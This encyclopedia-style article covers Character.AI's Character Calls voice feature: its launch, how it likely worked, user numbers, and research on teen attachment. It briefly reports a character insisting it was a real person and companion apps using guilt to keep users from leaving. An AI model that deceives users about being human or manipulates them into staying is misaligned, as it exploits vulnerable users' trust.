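# Character Calls: Character.AI's two-way voice chat with AI characters

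## Character.AI and its voices before calls, 2021 to March 2024

Character Calls is a two-way voice feature that the American chatbot service Character.AI added to its mobile app on 27 June 2024. It let users speak to a chatbot and hear a spoken answer, much as in a phone call. Each chatbot on the service plays a character, such as a celebrity, a fictional figure or someone wholly invented, and users wrote most of them. Character.AI is usually classed as a companion chatbot, which people use for company, role-play or emotional support rather than for tasks. The service's audience was young, and the feature became part of a wider dispute about attachment and children that was still going on when the company behind the service, Character Technologies, Inc., filed for bankruptcy in October 2026.

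Character Calls built on the service's text characters, which the public could use from 2022, and on Character Voice, a one-way feature that read a character's replies aloud.

### From Google to Character.AI

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded Character.AI in November 2021, after leaving Google. Both had worked there on language models, the AI systems that write a chatbot's next reply based on the conversation so far. Shazeer had helped invent the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's chatbots. De Freitas had led the team behind Meena, an experimental chatbot from 2020 that Google later renamed LaMDA.

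The two wanted to release this work to the public, but Google did not. Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law Project's *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024), which opened the first lawsuit over a young user's death, collects press reports on the dispute. According to those reports, Google turned down attempts to launch Meena because it "didn't meet the company's AI principles around safety and fairness", and declined to build the technology into its voice helper, Google Assistant. Shazeer complained in an interview that at Google he could not "do anything fun" with language models. The lawyers treat the refusals as evidence that the founders knew they were releasing something dangerous. The reports support a narrower conclusion, that Google had doubts about an earlier system and that its makers went elsewhere to release a successor.

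That successor opened to the public as a website in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. Investors valued the company at about $1 billion in March 2023, and a mobile app followed in May. Anyone could chat for free, but a $9.99-a-month subscription called c.ai+ offered faster replies, priority in the queue and early access to new features, so paying users heard the characters first. By January 2024 the site had about 3.5 million visitors a day, most of them between 16 and 30 years old.

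### How a user makes a character

The company's guide for creators, *character book*, offers a Quick mode that takes less than a minute and an Advanced mode for people who want to tinker. Either way the user fills in a form. Suppose someone wants to talk to Gus Pelletier, an invented retired ferry captain with a long memory and a low opinion of bridges. The form asks for these things:

- A name and a picture. A famous name does some of the work alone, since the language model has already absorbed a great deal of text about, say, Albert Einstein. Nobody has written about Gus Pelletier, so the other fields have to carry him.
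- A tagline, the single line that other users see beside the name in listings. For Gus it might be "Forty years on the lake, never once on time".
- A greeting, which opens every new chat. Gus's could be "Last boat's gone. You may as well sit down." If the creator leaves the field blank, the user has to start.
- A description of up to 500 characters, in which Gus sets out his history, his manner and what he likes to talk about.
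- A definition, the largest field, with room for up to 32,000 characters of free text. Creators mostly fill it with sample dialogue, so that the model has a pattern to imitate: how Gus tells a story, how he grumbles when someone praises a bridge.
- A voice, once the service had voices to offer.

Last, the creator decides who may talk to Gus. Anyone can talk to a public character, only people with the link can talk to an unlisted one, and only the creator can talk to a private one.

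In practice, most creators write very little. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2026) covers 2.1 million English greetings by around a million users, from characters collected between July 2024 and January 2025. Only 33% of the characters had a description and 4% had a definition. These percentages are rough, because Lee and Joseph started from creators on the homepage and followed links from one user to the next, which probably favours better-connected users. Still, the typical character seems to have had just a name, a tagline and a greeting, and the language model generated the rest. Borrowed material supplied some of the missing detail, since by a cautious count roughly one character in four came from an existing fandom, that is, from a book, game, series or band with a following.

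Suppose a stranger opens a chat with Gus, sees his greeting, and asks about the worst storm he ever sailed through. The language model composes a reply from what the creator wrote about Gus and the conversation so far. It might describe a November gale and a lorry sliding across the car deck, though the creator never wrote about that storm. According to the company's guide, replies also depend on the user's "persona", an optional self-description that users can attach to chats, and on users' star ratings of earlier replies, which slowly shift how a character responds.

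Gus's creator will never read the conversation about the storm either. Character.AI told users who asked that creators "can never see the conversations that you have with their characters". The creator can see how many people have talked to Gus but not what they or Gus said, and so has no way to notice if Gus turns cruel or flirtatious with a stranger.

Sources disagree about how firmly the form controls the character. The guide mildly warns creators that a character built to play a word game may follow along when the user changes the subject. Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law Project are much harsher. They allege that a character explicitly instructed not to behave sexually would do so anyway, and they argue that every word after the greeting is the company's own product. That argument has a legal purpose, since a company is easier to hold responsible for its own words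 than for those of its users. But their description of how the system works agrees with what the company told creators. All of this concerns text chat, but it also applies to characters with voices, because Gus's voice reads out the text that would have appeared on the screen.

### Character Voice

Before Character Voice, characters could speak only in a generic text-to-speech voice, produced by software that turns written words into audio. The voice wasn't matched to the character. Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law Project say Character Voice reached c.ai+ subscribers around November 2023. Character.AI opened it to all users in March 2024, with a 19 March post titled "Character Voice For Everyone".

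The record of the months in between is somewhat unclear. The lawyers write that in January the company sent emails about the feature to Sewell Setzer III, the 14-year-old whose death in February 2024 led to the lawsuit. They infer that he began using it almost at once. The emails would show that the company advertised the feature to him, but not that he turned it on.

Digital Trends' *How to use voice in Character.AI* describes a sound icon in the chat window that users clicked once to hear a character's replies as well as read them. Users still typed their own messages. TechRadar's *lets you talk to your favorite (synthetic) people on the phone* states that the feature gave only audio responses from the chatbot, although some later coverage describes people who could "speak with" characters from March 2024. The feature was free and at first worked only in English.

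Character.AI supplied ready-made voices and suggested a default while the creator was filling in the form. The lawyers allege that the company chose these suggestions to make each character more compelling, so that a young female character would get a young woman's voice and a celebrity would probably get the celebrity's own. A searchable public library offered voices supplied by other users, and anyone could make a new voice from a recording.

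Making a voice took a few minutes. The user uploaded a clear clip of 10 to 15 seconds. *Character AI's Generative AI Chatbots Learn to Speak Aloud* (2024) adds that users could also record one through the app's microphone. The software built a synthetic voice from the clip and played a short preview. The user then gave the voice a name and description and chose whether to keep it private or publish it. Gus's creator could have recorded a gravelly-voiced uncle, published the result as "Old lake captain", and made it Gus's default voice. Any user could still choose a different voice for Gus in their own chats, or use the uncle's voice for another character.

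The library grew quickly. Tarantola's *Character.AI just made talking to an avatar feel more real* put it at more than a million voices by the end of June 2024, counting both the company's and the users'.

Cloning a voice takes only a 10-to-15-second clip, and recordings of famous people are easy to find. The steps that Digital Trends lists include an extra confirmation before a voice goes public, but none requires the user to show that the person on the recording agreed. The 2026 version of Character.AI's community guidelines forbids characters or content that impersonate real people, public or private, without their permission, according to *Impersonation Prohibition*, a page on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. That version doesn't show what the company required in March 2024. The summary doesn't mention voices, though a cloned voice would presumably count as content.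 If the rule was already in force in 2024, it seems inconsistent with a service on which characters modelled on living celebrities were a familiar attraction.

### Who was allowed in

Character.AI officially admitted teenagers. In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2026) report that before the company restricted open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025, its terms of service set the minimum age at 13, or 16 for citizens and residents of the European Union. They note that Replika and Nomi, two rival companion services, officially accepted only adults. Character.AI's 2026 terms, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, still bar only people under 13 from signing up, or under 16 in the European Economic Area and the United Kingdom.

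Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law Project allege that Apple's and Google's app stores rated the app as safe for children under 13 until a few months before the lawsuit of October 2024, and that the company stopped marketing it that way around the time of its August 2024 deal with Google. This is an allegation from one side of a lawsuit. If it is accurate, parents who checked the store from the launch of Character Voice until that summer would have seen a lower age than the one in the company's terms.

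### Parasocial attachment

Much of the later criticism of Character.AI concerns users who grew attached to characters. The usual term is parasocial attachment, a bond that someone feels with a media figure, or here a chatbot, that cannot return it as a person would. The idea dates to 1956, when Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described how audiences came to feel that they knew performers on television and radio.

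*The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) uses their distinction between parasocial interaction, which happens while the programme is on, and a parasocial relationship, which lasts between programmes. A viewer who answers the newsreader's "good evening" is having a parasocial interaction. If the viewer misses the newsreader over the summer break, they have formed a parasocial relationship.

Schramm explains in *Parasocial Interactions and Relationships* that parasocial interaction is called one-sided because the performer's actions reach the viewer but the viewer's reactions cannot reach the performer. A newsreader, for example, never hears a viewer's reply.

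Gus, or at least the language model, does get the reply. If a user tells him that the dog died this morning, his next message will be about the dog. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) treats this ability to "talk back" as the key difference between AI companions and the figures of older media, and as a reason why users respond to them socially. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of Character.AI users, suggests that the answering also creates an "illusion of reciprocity", which could make the bond more potent than an ordinary parasocial one. This is plausible, but it rests partly on users' own reports, and the study does not compare the two kinds of bond.

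Researchers disagree about whether the term "parasocial" still fits people's relationships with chatbots. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* keeps the term but cites a 2025 review in which Liu warns that modern chatbots are more reciprocal and adaptive than anything Horton and Wohl had in mind. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers, instead describes a distinct "relationship-like form", in which users come to expect a companion to remember them and can be hurt when it forgets.

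One problem is that "one-sided" covers two separate facts about television. The viewer could not get a message through, and the performer did not care about the viewer in particular. A chatbot changes only the first. Gus's answer depends on what the user typed, but there is no real ferry captain who cares about the user. Namvarpour and colleagues refer to this gap when they describe exchanges that "feel reciprocal even when they are not". The gap is a good reason to keep the term, but it doesn't show that what psychologists learned about television fans holds for people whose favourite character replies at any hour. Even the older findings are mixed. Such bonds can lift a teenager's mood and ease loneliness, but very intense ones may go along with withdrawal from other people.

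Character Voice gave these characters voices that the audience could recognise, as Horton and Wohl's performers had always had. In March 2024, users still typed their side of the conversation.

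## The launch of Character Calls in June 2024: how a call worked and who used it

Character Calls let users talk to characters as well as listen to them. Character.AI launched the feature on 27 June 2024, free of charge. It was available only in the mobile app, not on the website (Mtechnesia, 2024). Users tapped a button in a character's chat window and started speaking. The company listed seven languages (English, Spanish, Portuguese, Russian, Korean, Japanese and Chinese) and promised more, whereas Character Voice had started in English only. Users could cut a character off mid-sentence by pressing "Tap to interrupt", and could switch between speech and typing during a conversation.

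The company described the experience as "like having a phone call with a friend" (Fisher, 2024, *Look Who’s Talking! Character.AI Launches Two-Way Avatar Conversation Feature*). Most of its suggested uses were ways to prepare for talking to people, such as practising a foreign language or rehearsing a job interview, but users could add a speaking character to a role-playing game too. Tarantola also mentions preparing for a stressful social occasion.

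The launch was well timed for Character.AI because OpenAI had announced on Tuesday of the same week that it would delay GPT-4o's advanced voice mode by a month. Singh, reporting the launch for Reuters, presented Character Calls as part of the competition between the two companies. GamesBeat's *Character.ai lets users voice chat with real or fictional AI-powered Characters* attributed the delay to concerns about content moderation.

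Other companies offered spoken conversation with a chatbot before Character.AI did. In MLOps Community's *How LiveKit Became An AI Company By Accident* (2025), the engineer Russ d'Sa recalls helping OpenAI ship an earlier voice mode for ChatGPT in September 2023. Arc Search, a mobile search app, added phone-style calls in May 2024. Character.AI added the ability to call characters that other users had written, in voices that other users had cloned.

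### One turn of a call

Only part of the technical design is on record. D'Sa's company, LiveKit, supplies the infrastructure that carries live audio and video between people's devices and remote computers. On 4 June 2024, three weeks before the launch, LiveKit wrote that it had helped both OpenAI and Character.AI add sight, hearing and speech to their models. Its homepage later listed Character.AI among the customers whose calls the company carried. These statements are good evidence that LiveKit carried the audio, but they don't cover which models recognized and produced speech, or how Character.AI connected them.

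Character Calls most likely used a chain of three programs. LiveKit's *Voice agent architecture* describes the standard version, in which speech-to-text software transcribes the user, a language model writes a reply, and text-to-speech software reads it out. This is a fairly safe inference, because Character Voice already provided text-to-speech, and switching to typing mid-conversation is simple if every spoken turn becomes text. The main alternative was a single model that takes in speech and produces speech, like the one OpenAI had just postponed.

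Suppose a user rings Gus Pelletier, the invented ferry captain, and asks about his worst storm. On the chain design, the turn would go like this:

1. The phone's microphone picks up the question, and the app sends the sound to a server in small packets while the user is still talking.
2. Speech-to-text software turns the sound into the words "What was the worst storm you ever sailed through?"
3. The system decides that the user has finished.
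4. The language model receives the question along with whatever Gus's creator wrote about him and the conversation so far, just as it would in a typed chat. It writes a reply about a November gale.
5. Text-to-speech software reads the reply in the gravelly voice that Gus's creator chose.
6. The server sends the sound back and the phone plays it.

Sending live audio over the web is hard because HTTP, the protocol behind web pages, was designed for text. D'Sa points out that the "HT" stands for "hypertext". A web page can wait for missing data to arrive, but the same wait would interrupt a voice. Live audio therefore generally uses WebRTC, a set of methods that can skip a lost packet and carry on. Video-call services use it too.

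The third step is difficult because people pause in the middle of sentences. Someone who says "What was the worst..." and stops to think has not finished their turn. The crudest solution is to wait for a fixed period of silence. Hugging Face's *The Voice Agent Latency Playbook* describes a more careful method, in which one program detects silence and another reads the transcript to judge whether the sentence is complete. According to the guide, without some such detector, users would have to press a button to talk. Character.AI's method for detecting the end of a turn is undocumented.

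When a user interrupts, the system has to stop playback and start listening, and AI Engineer (2026) notes that this needs a separate path through the software. A system that listens for interruptions can also mistake a cough or a television for one. "Tap to interrupt" avoided that risk by having the user press a button, but this made calls less like phone conversations, where people can interrupt by speaking.

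### Delay and tone

Latency is the delay between the end of the user's speech and the start of the spoken reply. A similar delay matters little in a text chat, because the user can look away while waiting and a message reads the same whether it took half a second or three. On a call, silence can sound like hesitation, disapproval or a dropped line, and a caller who hears nothing is likely to start talking again just as the answer arrives.

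People are also used to very quick replies. Knowledge Space, a set of anonymous engineering notes, puts the tolerable delay in conversation at 300 to 500 milliseconds. An OpenAI engineer quoted in WebRTC.ventures' *WebRTC Live #114* (2026) says latency must be very low for people to feel they are talking to "a real human".

A chain of programs has trouble meeting that standard because each one adds delay. The sum below is illustrative and uses no measurements of Character Calls. The ranges for the three main programs come from Knowledge Space. The quick case for deciding that the user has finished speaking is roughly 50 milliseconds, the time a model needs to judge the transcript, according to LiveKit's *Using a transformer to improve end of turn detection*. The slow case is a fixed silence of 800 milliseconds, an example LiveKit uses elsewhere. The 100 milliseconds for the network is an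 assumption taken from the worldwide figure that LiveKit advertises.

| Step | Quick case (ms) | Slow case (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding that the user has finished | 50 | 800 |
| Speech-to-text | 100 | 500 |
| Language model | 350 | 1,000 |
| Text-to-speech | 75 | 200 |
| Network | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 675 | 2,600 |

So Gus would begin to answer between two-thirds of a second and 2.6 seconds after the question. A real system can be faster than this sum if it overlaps the steps, for instance by transcribing while the user is still speaking. It can also be slower because of the network, which Twilio's *A Guide to Core Latency in AI Voice Agents (Cascaded Edition)* lists among the most variable sources of delay, since it depends on things like congestion near the user's home. Character.AI told reporters that it had reduced latency, but the launch coverage gives no figure.

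In the slow case, shortening the 800 milliseconds of silence would save the most time. If the system cuts the wait to 300 milliseconds, Gus will answer faster, but he will also talk over anyone who pauses to think.

Converting speech to text also discards nearly everything about how the user spoke. If a user tells Gus "I'm fine" after a long pause, in a cracking voice, the language model gets the same two words it would get from someone cheerful. Sarcasm, laughter and tears are also lost unless the transcription software labels them, as is the sound of a child's voice. Some systems use features of the sound to judge whose turn it is to speak, but the language model doesn't necessarily receive those features.

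Tone is also lost in the reply, because the text-to-speech software has to infer from the words alone how Gus should sound when he describes the gale. A cloned voice can reproduce the uncle's rasp, but a clip of 10 to 15 seconds contains little about how he would tell a sad story. According to LiveKit, models that go directly from speech to speech can sound more realistic but give developers less flexibility. If Character Calls did use the chain, users heard an expressive voice from a system that had only a transcript of what they said.

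### Twenty million calls

Character.AI said that more than 3 million people had made more than 20 million calls before general release, and every report of these figures relies on the company. OODA Loop's *Character.AI now allows users to talk with AI avatars over calls* attributes them to a test ahead of the public launch, and Singh's report to the "early rollout".

Those figures average about 6.7 calls per person. The total may be a sign of "strong engagement", as Singh writes, but the average fits very different patterns of use. Nearly everyone may have made six or seven calls, or 2.7 million people may have tried the feature twice and stopped while the other 300,000 made about 49 calls each. In the second case, the heavy users would matter most for questions about attachment.

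The company didn't say how long the test lasted either. Over a week, 6.7 calls is nearly one a day, and over a month it is one every four or five days. The company also didn't say how long the calls were, so a three-second call may count the same as an hour-long one. The figures do show that many people tried the feature. For comparison, the website had about 3.5 million visitors a day in January 2024.

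Most of the testers were probably not paying. *Character.AI破产启示录* (杨, 2026), a Chinese article on the company's collapse that draws on reporting by The Information, puts the number of subscribers at about 139,000. Even if c.ai+ had five times as many in spring 2024 and all of them tried calls, more than three-quarters of the 3 million callers would have been using the free service.

Nobody appears to have published an age breakdown of callers, so any estimate of how many were young has to start from the audience of the whole service, most of whom used text. 杨 reports that the service had more than 20 million monthly users, who spent an average of 75 minutes a day on it. Most of the website's visitors were aged 16 to 30, a range that includes both schoolchildren and adults. The terms of service allowed users aged 13 and over in most countries. Calls were free, and neither Singh nor GamesBeat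 mentions a separate age limit for them.

It would therefore be very surprising if no teenagers were among the callers. As an illustration, if one caller in twenty was under 18, that would be 150,000 people. Callers may also have differed in age from people who typed. Teenagers have phones and free evenings, but many live with parents who could overhear them, which makes a call harder to keep private than a typed chat.

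The company's own records might not show who used the feature. Hwb's *Character.AI*, a guide for families from the Welsh government, states that the service did not verify ages and that users could easily enter a false date of birth. More than one person can also use the same account. RoboRhythms' *They Just Paywalled Voice Calls on Character AI*, a blog post that collects users' comments, includes one from a parent who used the feature to let the children talk to Santa, and the records would list those children, if at all, as an adult.

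The same post describes some of the ways people used calls, though the blog promotes rival services and its examples are not a representative sample. Some users practised English without fear of embarrassment, as the company had suggested. Others called a character during a panic attack or on a lonely walk. Some put two phones side by side and let the characters talk to each other.

### After the launch

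In August 2024, just over a month after the launch, Google hired back Shazeer and De Freitas. 杨 reports that the deal also included a licence to Character.AI's core technology, and that Shazeer moved to OpenAI in 2026. Character.AI kept running the service without its founders and increasingly relied on language models from other developers.

It isn't clear how this affected calls, because there is no public record of which model calls used at any given time. In a chain of separate programs, a company can replace the language model without changing the voices, so a user who called Gus in 2025 might have heard the captain's same gravelly voice while a different model generated his stories.

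Access to calls became more limited, although the dates are uncertain. Sacra, an investment research firm, lists voice calls as a c.ai+ feature in a profile with revenue figures from July 2025. RoboRhythms published two undated complaints. *Voice Call Limits on Character AI is a Slap in the Face* says that free users get three calls a day, while the other, about the paywall, says that free users had lost calls altogether and that the company had not announced the change. These may be successive policies, or the company may have treated accounts differently.

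Later evidence suggests that free users' calls were limited rather than blocked completely. Wyse's *Character.AI pricing, features, company info, and alternatives* lists "unlimited voice calls" as a benefit of c.ai+ in April 2026. CostBench's *Character.ai Free Plan 2026* (2026), a price tracker's page from November, lists limited calls on the free plan and unlimited calls for subscribers. Free users therefore probably lost unlimited calls sometime in 2025, and by April 2026 at the latest if Wyse's list is right.

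RoboRhythms argues that the limits fell hardest on people who had trouble with the text version, such as users with dyslexia or poor eyesight. The blog has rival services to sell, but the point is fair, since a call could be the only comfortable way for those users to use the service. The company also had costs to consider. In March 2026, replying to a complaint about advertisements on Google Play's *Character AI* page, it wrote that running the service was expensive. In the chain design, a spoken turn costs more than a typed one because two more programs have to run.

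In October 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reported a ban on open-ended chat for users under 18, which presumably ended their calls too. Adults could still call characters such as Gus a year later. When the company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, it told users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that all its services were still available.

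## Warnings about attachment and young users before the first lawsuit

The first lawsuit over a young user's death was filed on 22 October 2024. A consumer group, the BBC, The Verge and an Australian news site had already published concerns about people's attachment to chatbots. All four wrote before Character.AI launched calls, and mostly about typed conversations.

### September 2023 to June 2024

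Public Citizen, an American consumer group, published *Chatbots Are Not People* on 26 September 2023. Rick Claypool, a research director there, wrote it about human-like chatbots in general and named Character.AI among the prominent start-ups. He argued that people tend to imagine a mind behind anything that talks, and that companies can strengthen or weaken that tendency through design. He listed features that strengthen it, including speech, "especially if the voice sounds like a real person", hesitations such as "um", and anecdotes about a life outside the app. Gus, the invented ferry captain, has such a voice and tells such anecdotes.

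Claypool relied on press reports about people who had become deeply involved with other chatbots, and on earlier research in psychology and marketing. He collected no new data. Some of the earlier research involved voice. In a 2014 study, people trusted a self-driving car more when it had human-like features, including speech, although the car drove no better. That study concerned trust, which is different from attachment.

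Claypool wanted a ban on marketing human-like AI to anyone under 18, along with repeated reminders that a chatbot is not a person. He also relayed a suggestion from AI researchers that companies change the pitch of synthetic voices so that they clearly don't sound human. Character.AI soon did nearly the opposite with its cloned voices. Claypool wrote before Character Voice launched and didn't discuss the service's own voices.

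Tidy's *Young people turning to AI therapist bots* (2024), published by the BBC in January, reported that a character called Psychologist had received 78 million messages in just over a year. Sam Zaia, a psychology student from New Zealand, had made it for himself because his friends were busy and therapy was too expensive. Strangers then told him they used it too, often at times like 2 a.m. when they couldn't talk to a friend or a therapist. Theresa Plewman, a psychotherapist who tried the character, said it gave her advice about depression when she had told it only that she felt sad. She didn't consider it a competent therapist, but she thought its immediacy might help people in need.

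The only mention of voice was Zaia's guess that texting is "potentially less daunting than picking up the phone". If he was right, calls would have put off some of the people who most wanted to confide in a character. Ragni (2024) retold the BBC's story a week later in *Teens are reaching out to AI therapy bots at Character.ai* and added that researchers had reached no consensus on chatbots in psychotherapy.

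For *The teens making friends with AI chatbots* (Lucas, 2024), published in The Verge on 4 May, Lucas interviewed four users under 18 and gave them aliases. Aaron, a 15-year-old in Canada who had fallen out with his friends, said that the Psychologist character had helped him accept the loss. He also said, "I think I may be a little addicted to it." Hawk, who was 17, felt that characters had been good practice for talking to people, but was still more comfortable alone in a dark room than out with friends.

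Lucas's article also describes The Verge's own test chats, in which the Psychologist character suggested diagnoses based on one-line messages and insisted that it was "definitely a real person". The company did not respond to requests for comment. Four interviews can't show how common comfort or worry about overuse was, but they do show that one person could feel both. Nobody in the article mentions voice, although Character Voice was already open to everyone.

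*'I need to go outside'* (Chung, 2024) was published on news.com.au on 23 June, four days before calls launched. Its evidence came mostly from anonymous Reddit users and does not amount to a clinical finding. One user reported failing at school after using Character.AI instead of doing schoolwork, and another reported using it for an average of eight hours a day. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, said most people "don't realise how many young people are extremely addicted". Rocky Scopelliti, a futurologist, called for regulation to deal with addiction and emotional manipulation.

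Chung described Character Voice and a microphone that users could speak into, presumably to dictate their messages, but only as features. Chung also mentioned *Her*, the 2013 film in which a man develops a relationship with an AI assistant voiced by Scarlett Johansson, but did not suggest that the service's own voices made users more attached.

### The argument that speech deepens attachment

Claypool's reasoning applies better to calls than to anything Character.AI offered when he wrote. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (Hamada and Gu, 2026) notes, citing earlier research, that people treat a voice as a cue when they judge whether a partner has a mind. On a call, users hear Gus's rasp in every sentence, whereas in a typed chat they have to imagine how he sounds.

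A call also happens in real time. If a user types that the dog has died, Gus's reply can wait in the chat window, but on a call the sympathetic answer comes about as quickly as a person's would, and the user has to stay on the line to hear it. Calls are also harder to leave, since people seldom hang up without saying goodbye. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit of six companion apps, five of which responded to users' farewells with tactics, such as guilt, that increased engagement. That finding isn't about voice, but a plea to stay may be harder to ignore when the user can hear it.

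Callers also see fewer reminders that the speaker is software. Typed chats carried a warning that everything characters say is made up, but a caller holding the phone to one ear can't read it. It's unclear how much this matters, because Claypool thought people could become attached even when they knew they were talking to a machine. If so, the argument rests mostly on the voice and the timing.

Speech can also spoil the illusion. A user who had imagined a better Gus might go back to typing after a call with a wrong accent, a long delay or a misjudged tone.

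Calls are also harder to fit into a day than typed chats. Some of the heaviest users in Chung's article described using the service at school or late at night. A pupil can discreetly type to Gus during class but can't call him. Even if calls are more absorbing per minute, they could lead to less attachment overall because users would spend less time on them.

### Comfort and practice

Users responded to the critics by saying that characters helped them. Frankie, a 15-year-old whom Lucas interviewed, used his character for "free therapy" because he didn't want to unload his problems on friends. Aaron practised being assertive without the risk of embarrassing himself. Character.AI's spokeswoman told the BBC that the company was happy people were "finding great support and connection", but that they should consult professionals for advice.

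Kelly Merrill Jr., who studies communication technologies at the University of Cincinnati, agreed in part. He told Lucas that research on mental health chatbots was largely positive and that they could ease depression, anxiety and stress. He was less sure that teenagers could apply what they learned to in-person friendships. If their first attempts went badly, they might go back to the chatbot and find it even harder to interact with people.

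Merrill's first point may not cover characters like Psychologist. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a 2026 review, separates chatbots that deliver a structured therapy programme from companion chatbots for open-ended talk. Most of the randomised trials tested the therapy programmes. The review describes the evidence that companions relieve loneliness as emerging at best. It also reports that studies have documented dependence in some groups of users but have not measured how often companions cause it in the population.

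In Scientific American's *Teens Are Flocking to AI Chatbots. Is this Healthy?*, the psychologist Elizabeth Englander says chatbots may give isolated teenagers company and a chance to practise conversation. She also cites a Stanford study of students who used Replika, a rival service, in which 3% felt that it had directly helped them avoid suicide. Even that small share would matter a great deal if those students were right, but the figure relies on their own judgement of what would otherwise have happened. Englander's reservation is that human friends can be tired or crabby, and children learn from coping with that. A chatbot character may grumble, but it is always available to talk.

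UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a randomised study of 296 first-semester university students. For two weeks, each student either texted a randomly chosen peer, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote a one-sentence daily journal. Only the students who texted a peer became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

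That seriously weakens the claim that chatbots cure loneliness, but it doesn't fully address Aaron's case. The researchers gave each student in the first group a stranger to text, and a 15-year-old who has just lost his friends may not have one. The study also used only text. Calls have one clear advantage for practising conversation, because the user has to find words quickly and say them aloud, as in the job interviews that Character.AI suggested rehearsing.

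### Text against two kinds of voice

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab tested the effect of voice directly in a four-week study of 981 adults using ChatGPT, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to one type of conversation: personal, non-personal or open-ended. A personal prompt might ask what the participant was most grateful for, and a non-personal one whether remote work improves productivity. Participants reported their loneliness, their contact with real people, their emotional dependence on the chatbot and any problematic use.

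The first results, in March 2025, looked mildly favourable to voice. OpenAI's companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), found that both voice groups reported less loneliness, dependence and problematic use than the text group, after adjusting for how long people had used the chatbot. The laboratories' joint summary, OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), added that voice was associated with better well-being when people used it briefly, but with worse outcomes when they used it for long periods every day.

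Fang and colleagues withdrew most of these findings in October 2025, when they revised the paper's abstract. They now report no significant effects from any of the assigned conditions. People who chose to use the chatbot more did consistently worse, whichever group they were in. The revised findings don't support the idea that voice is more comforting than text, or that heavy use of voice is worse than heavy use of text.

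The link with heavy use could also run either way, since long conversations may make people lonelier and lonely people may talk for longer. That makes the March adjustment for time spent risky. If an engaging voice keeps lonely people talking while cheerful ones hang up, then among participants who talked for half an hour a day, the voice users would be lonelier to begin with than the text users, and random assignment would no longer make the comparison fair. Hamada and Gu warn against this kind of adjustment when they discuss experiments with talking avatars.

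Voice probably had no large average effect on these adults over four weeks, though the lack of a significant result doesn't rule out a small one. If the participants were split equally among the three modes, each group had about 327 people. A simple comparison of two groups that size would usually detect a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation, which psychologists generally call small.

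The trial differed from calls on Character.AI in several ways. It excluded under-18s, and nearly 70% of its participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode before. ChatGPT also had no fictional setting or backstory, and it wasn't a character from a participant's favourite book. The 981 participants exchanged just over 300,000 messages with it, or about 11 per person per day, which is light use compared with the eight hours that one of Chung's Reddit users reported.

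An average can also hide a small group of strongly attached users. In a separate analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions, OpenAI found that emotional engagement was rare. Even among the heaviest users of its Advanced Voice Mode, only a small group had emotionally expressive conversations much of the time. Those users were more likely to say they considered ChatGPT a friend. This doesn't show that voice caused the feeling, because they chose to use voice mode.

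The trial gives some support to Zaia's guess about phone calls. According to the March summary, text users' conversations contained more signs of emotion per message than voice users' did. Some people may find it easier to confess things in text than aloud.

### What teenagers wrote on Reddit

Namvarpour and colleagues studied Character.AI users in the age group that the trial left out. They searched the service's main Reddit forum for posts written between January 2023 and April 2025 containing terms such as "addict", "attach" and "unhealthy". A language model picked out posts that seemed to come from 13-to-17-year-olds, and the researchers checked its choices by hand. This left 318 posts from 291 accounts.

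The team compared the posts with the six signs in a standard description of behavioural addiction: the activity dominates a person's thoughts, lifts their mood, takes up more and more time, causes conflict, leaves them distressed when they stop and draws them back after they quit. They found all six across the posts, though they prefer the word "overreliance" to "addiction". The table gives some of their counts, and a post can appear in more than one row.

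| What the post described | Posts | Share of 318 |
|---|---|---|
| Frustration at the writer's own use | 60 | 18.9% |
| Attachment to characters | 43 | 13.5% |
| Putting Character.AI before everything else | 40 | 12.6% |
| Using it to cope with stress or distress | 39 | 12.3% |
| Turning to it out of loneliness or isolation | 24 | 7.6% |
| Using it less after new friendships or relationships | 18 | 5.7% |
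| Going back after quitting | 15 | 4.7% |

Many of the teenagers had started using Character.AI for comfort or to make up stories. Some had created a character to stand in for a missing or unkind parent. The teenagers described losing sleep, getting worse grades and ignoring friends' messages, and one reported 89 hours of screen time in a week. Others gradually stopped once they had company, like the Reddit user in Chung's article who quit after getting a girlfriend. A few left because stricter filters had made the characters dull.

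These posts are good evidence of what overreliance felt like to the teenagers who wrote them, but they can't show how common it was, because the researchers searched for words that people use when something has gone wrong. Teenagers who use the app without trouble have little reason to post about addiction. The ages are also partly guesswork, since the model could infer them from clues in the text. A single researcher coded all the posts after discussing the categories with the team.

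None of the study's categories concerns voice. Character Voice and Character Calls both launched during the period it covers, so some of these teenagers may have spoken to the characters they missed, but the published counts don't distinguish them from those who only typed. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* sorts teenagers' Reddit discussions of companion chatbots into 53 topics, grouped under themes that include emotional support, attachment and harm. It is similarly limited to what people chose to post.

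One trial also gives reason to be careful with the word "addiction". *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a 21-day randomised trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion every day or played word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming. But people assigned to a companion may respond differently from teenagers who seek one out when they are unhappy.

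### Voice research since the trial

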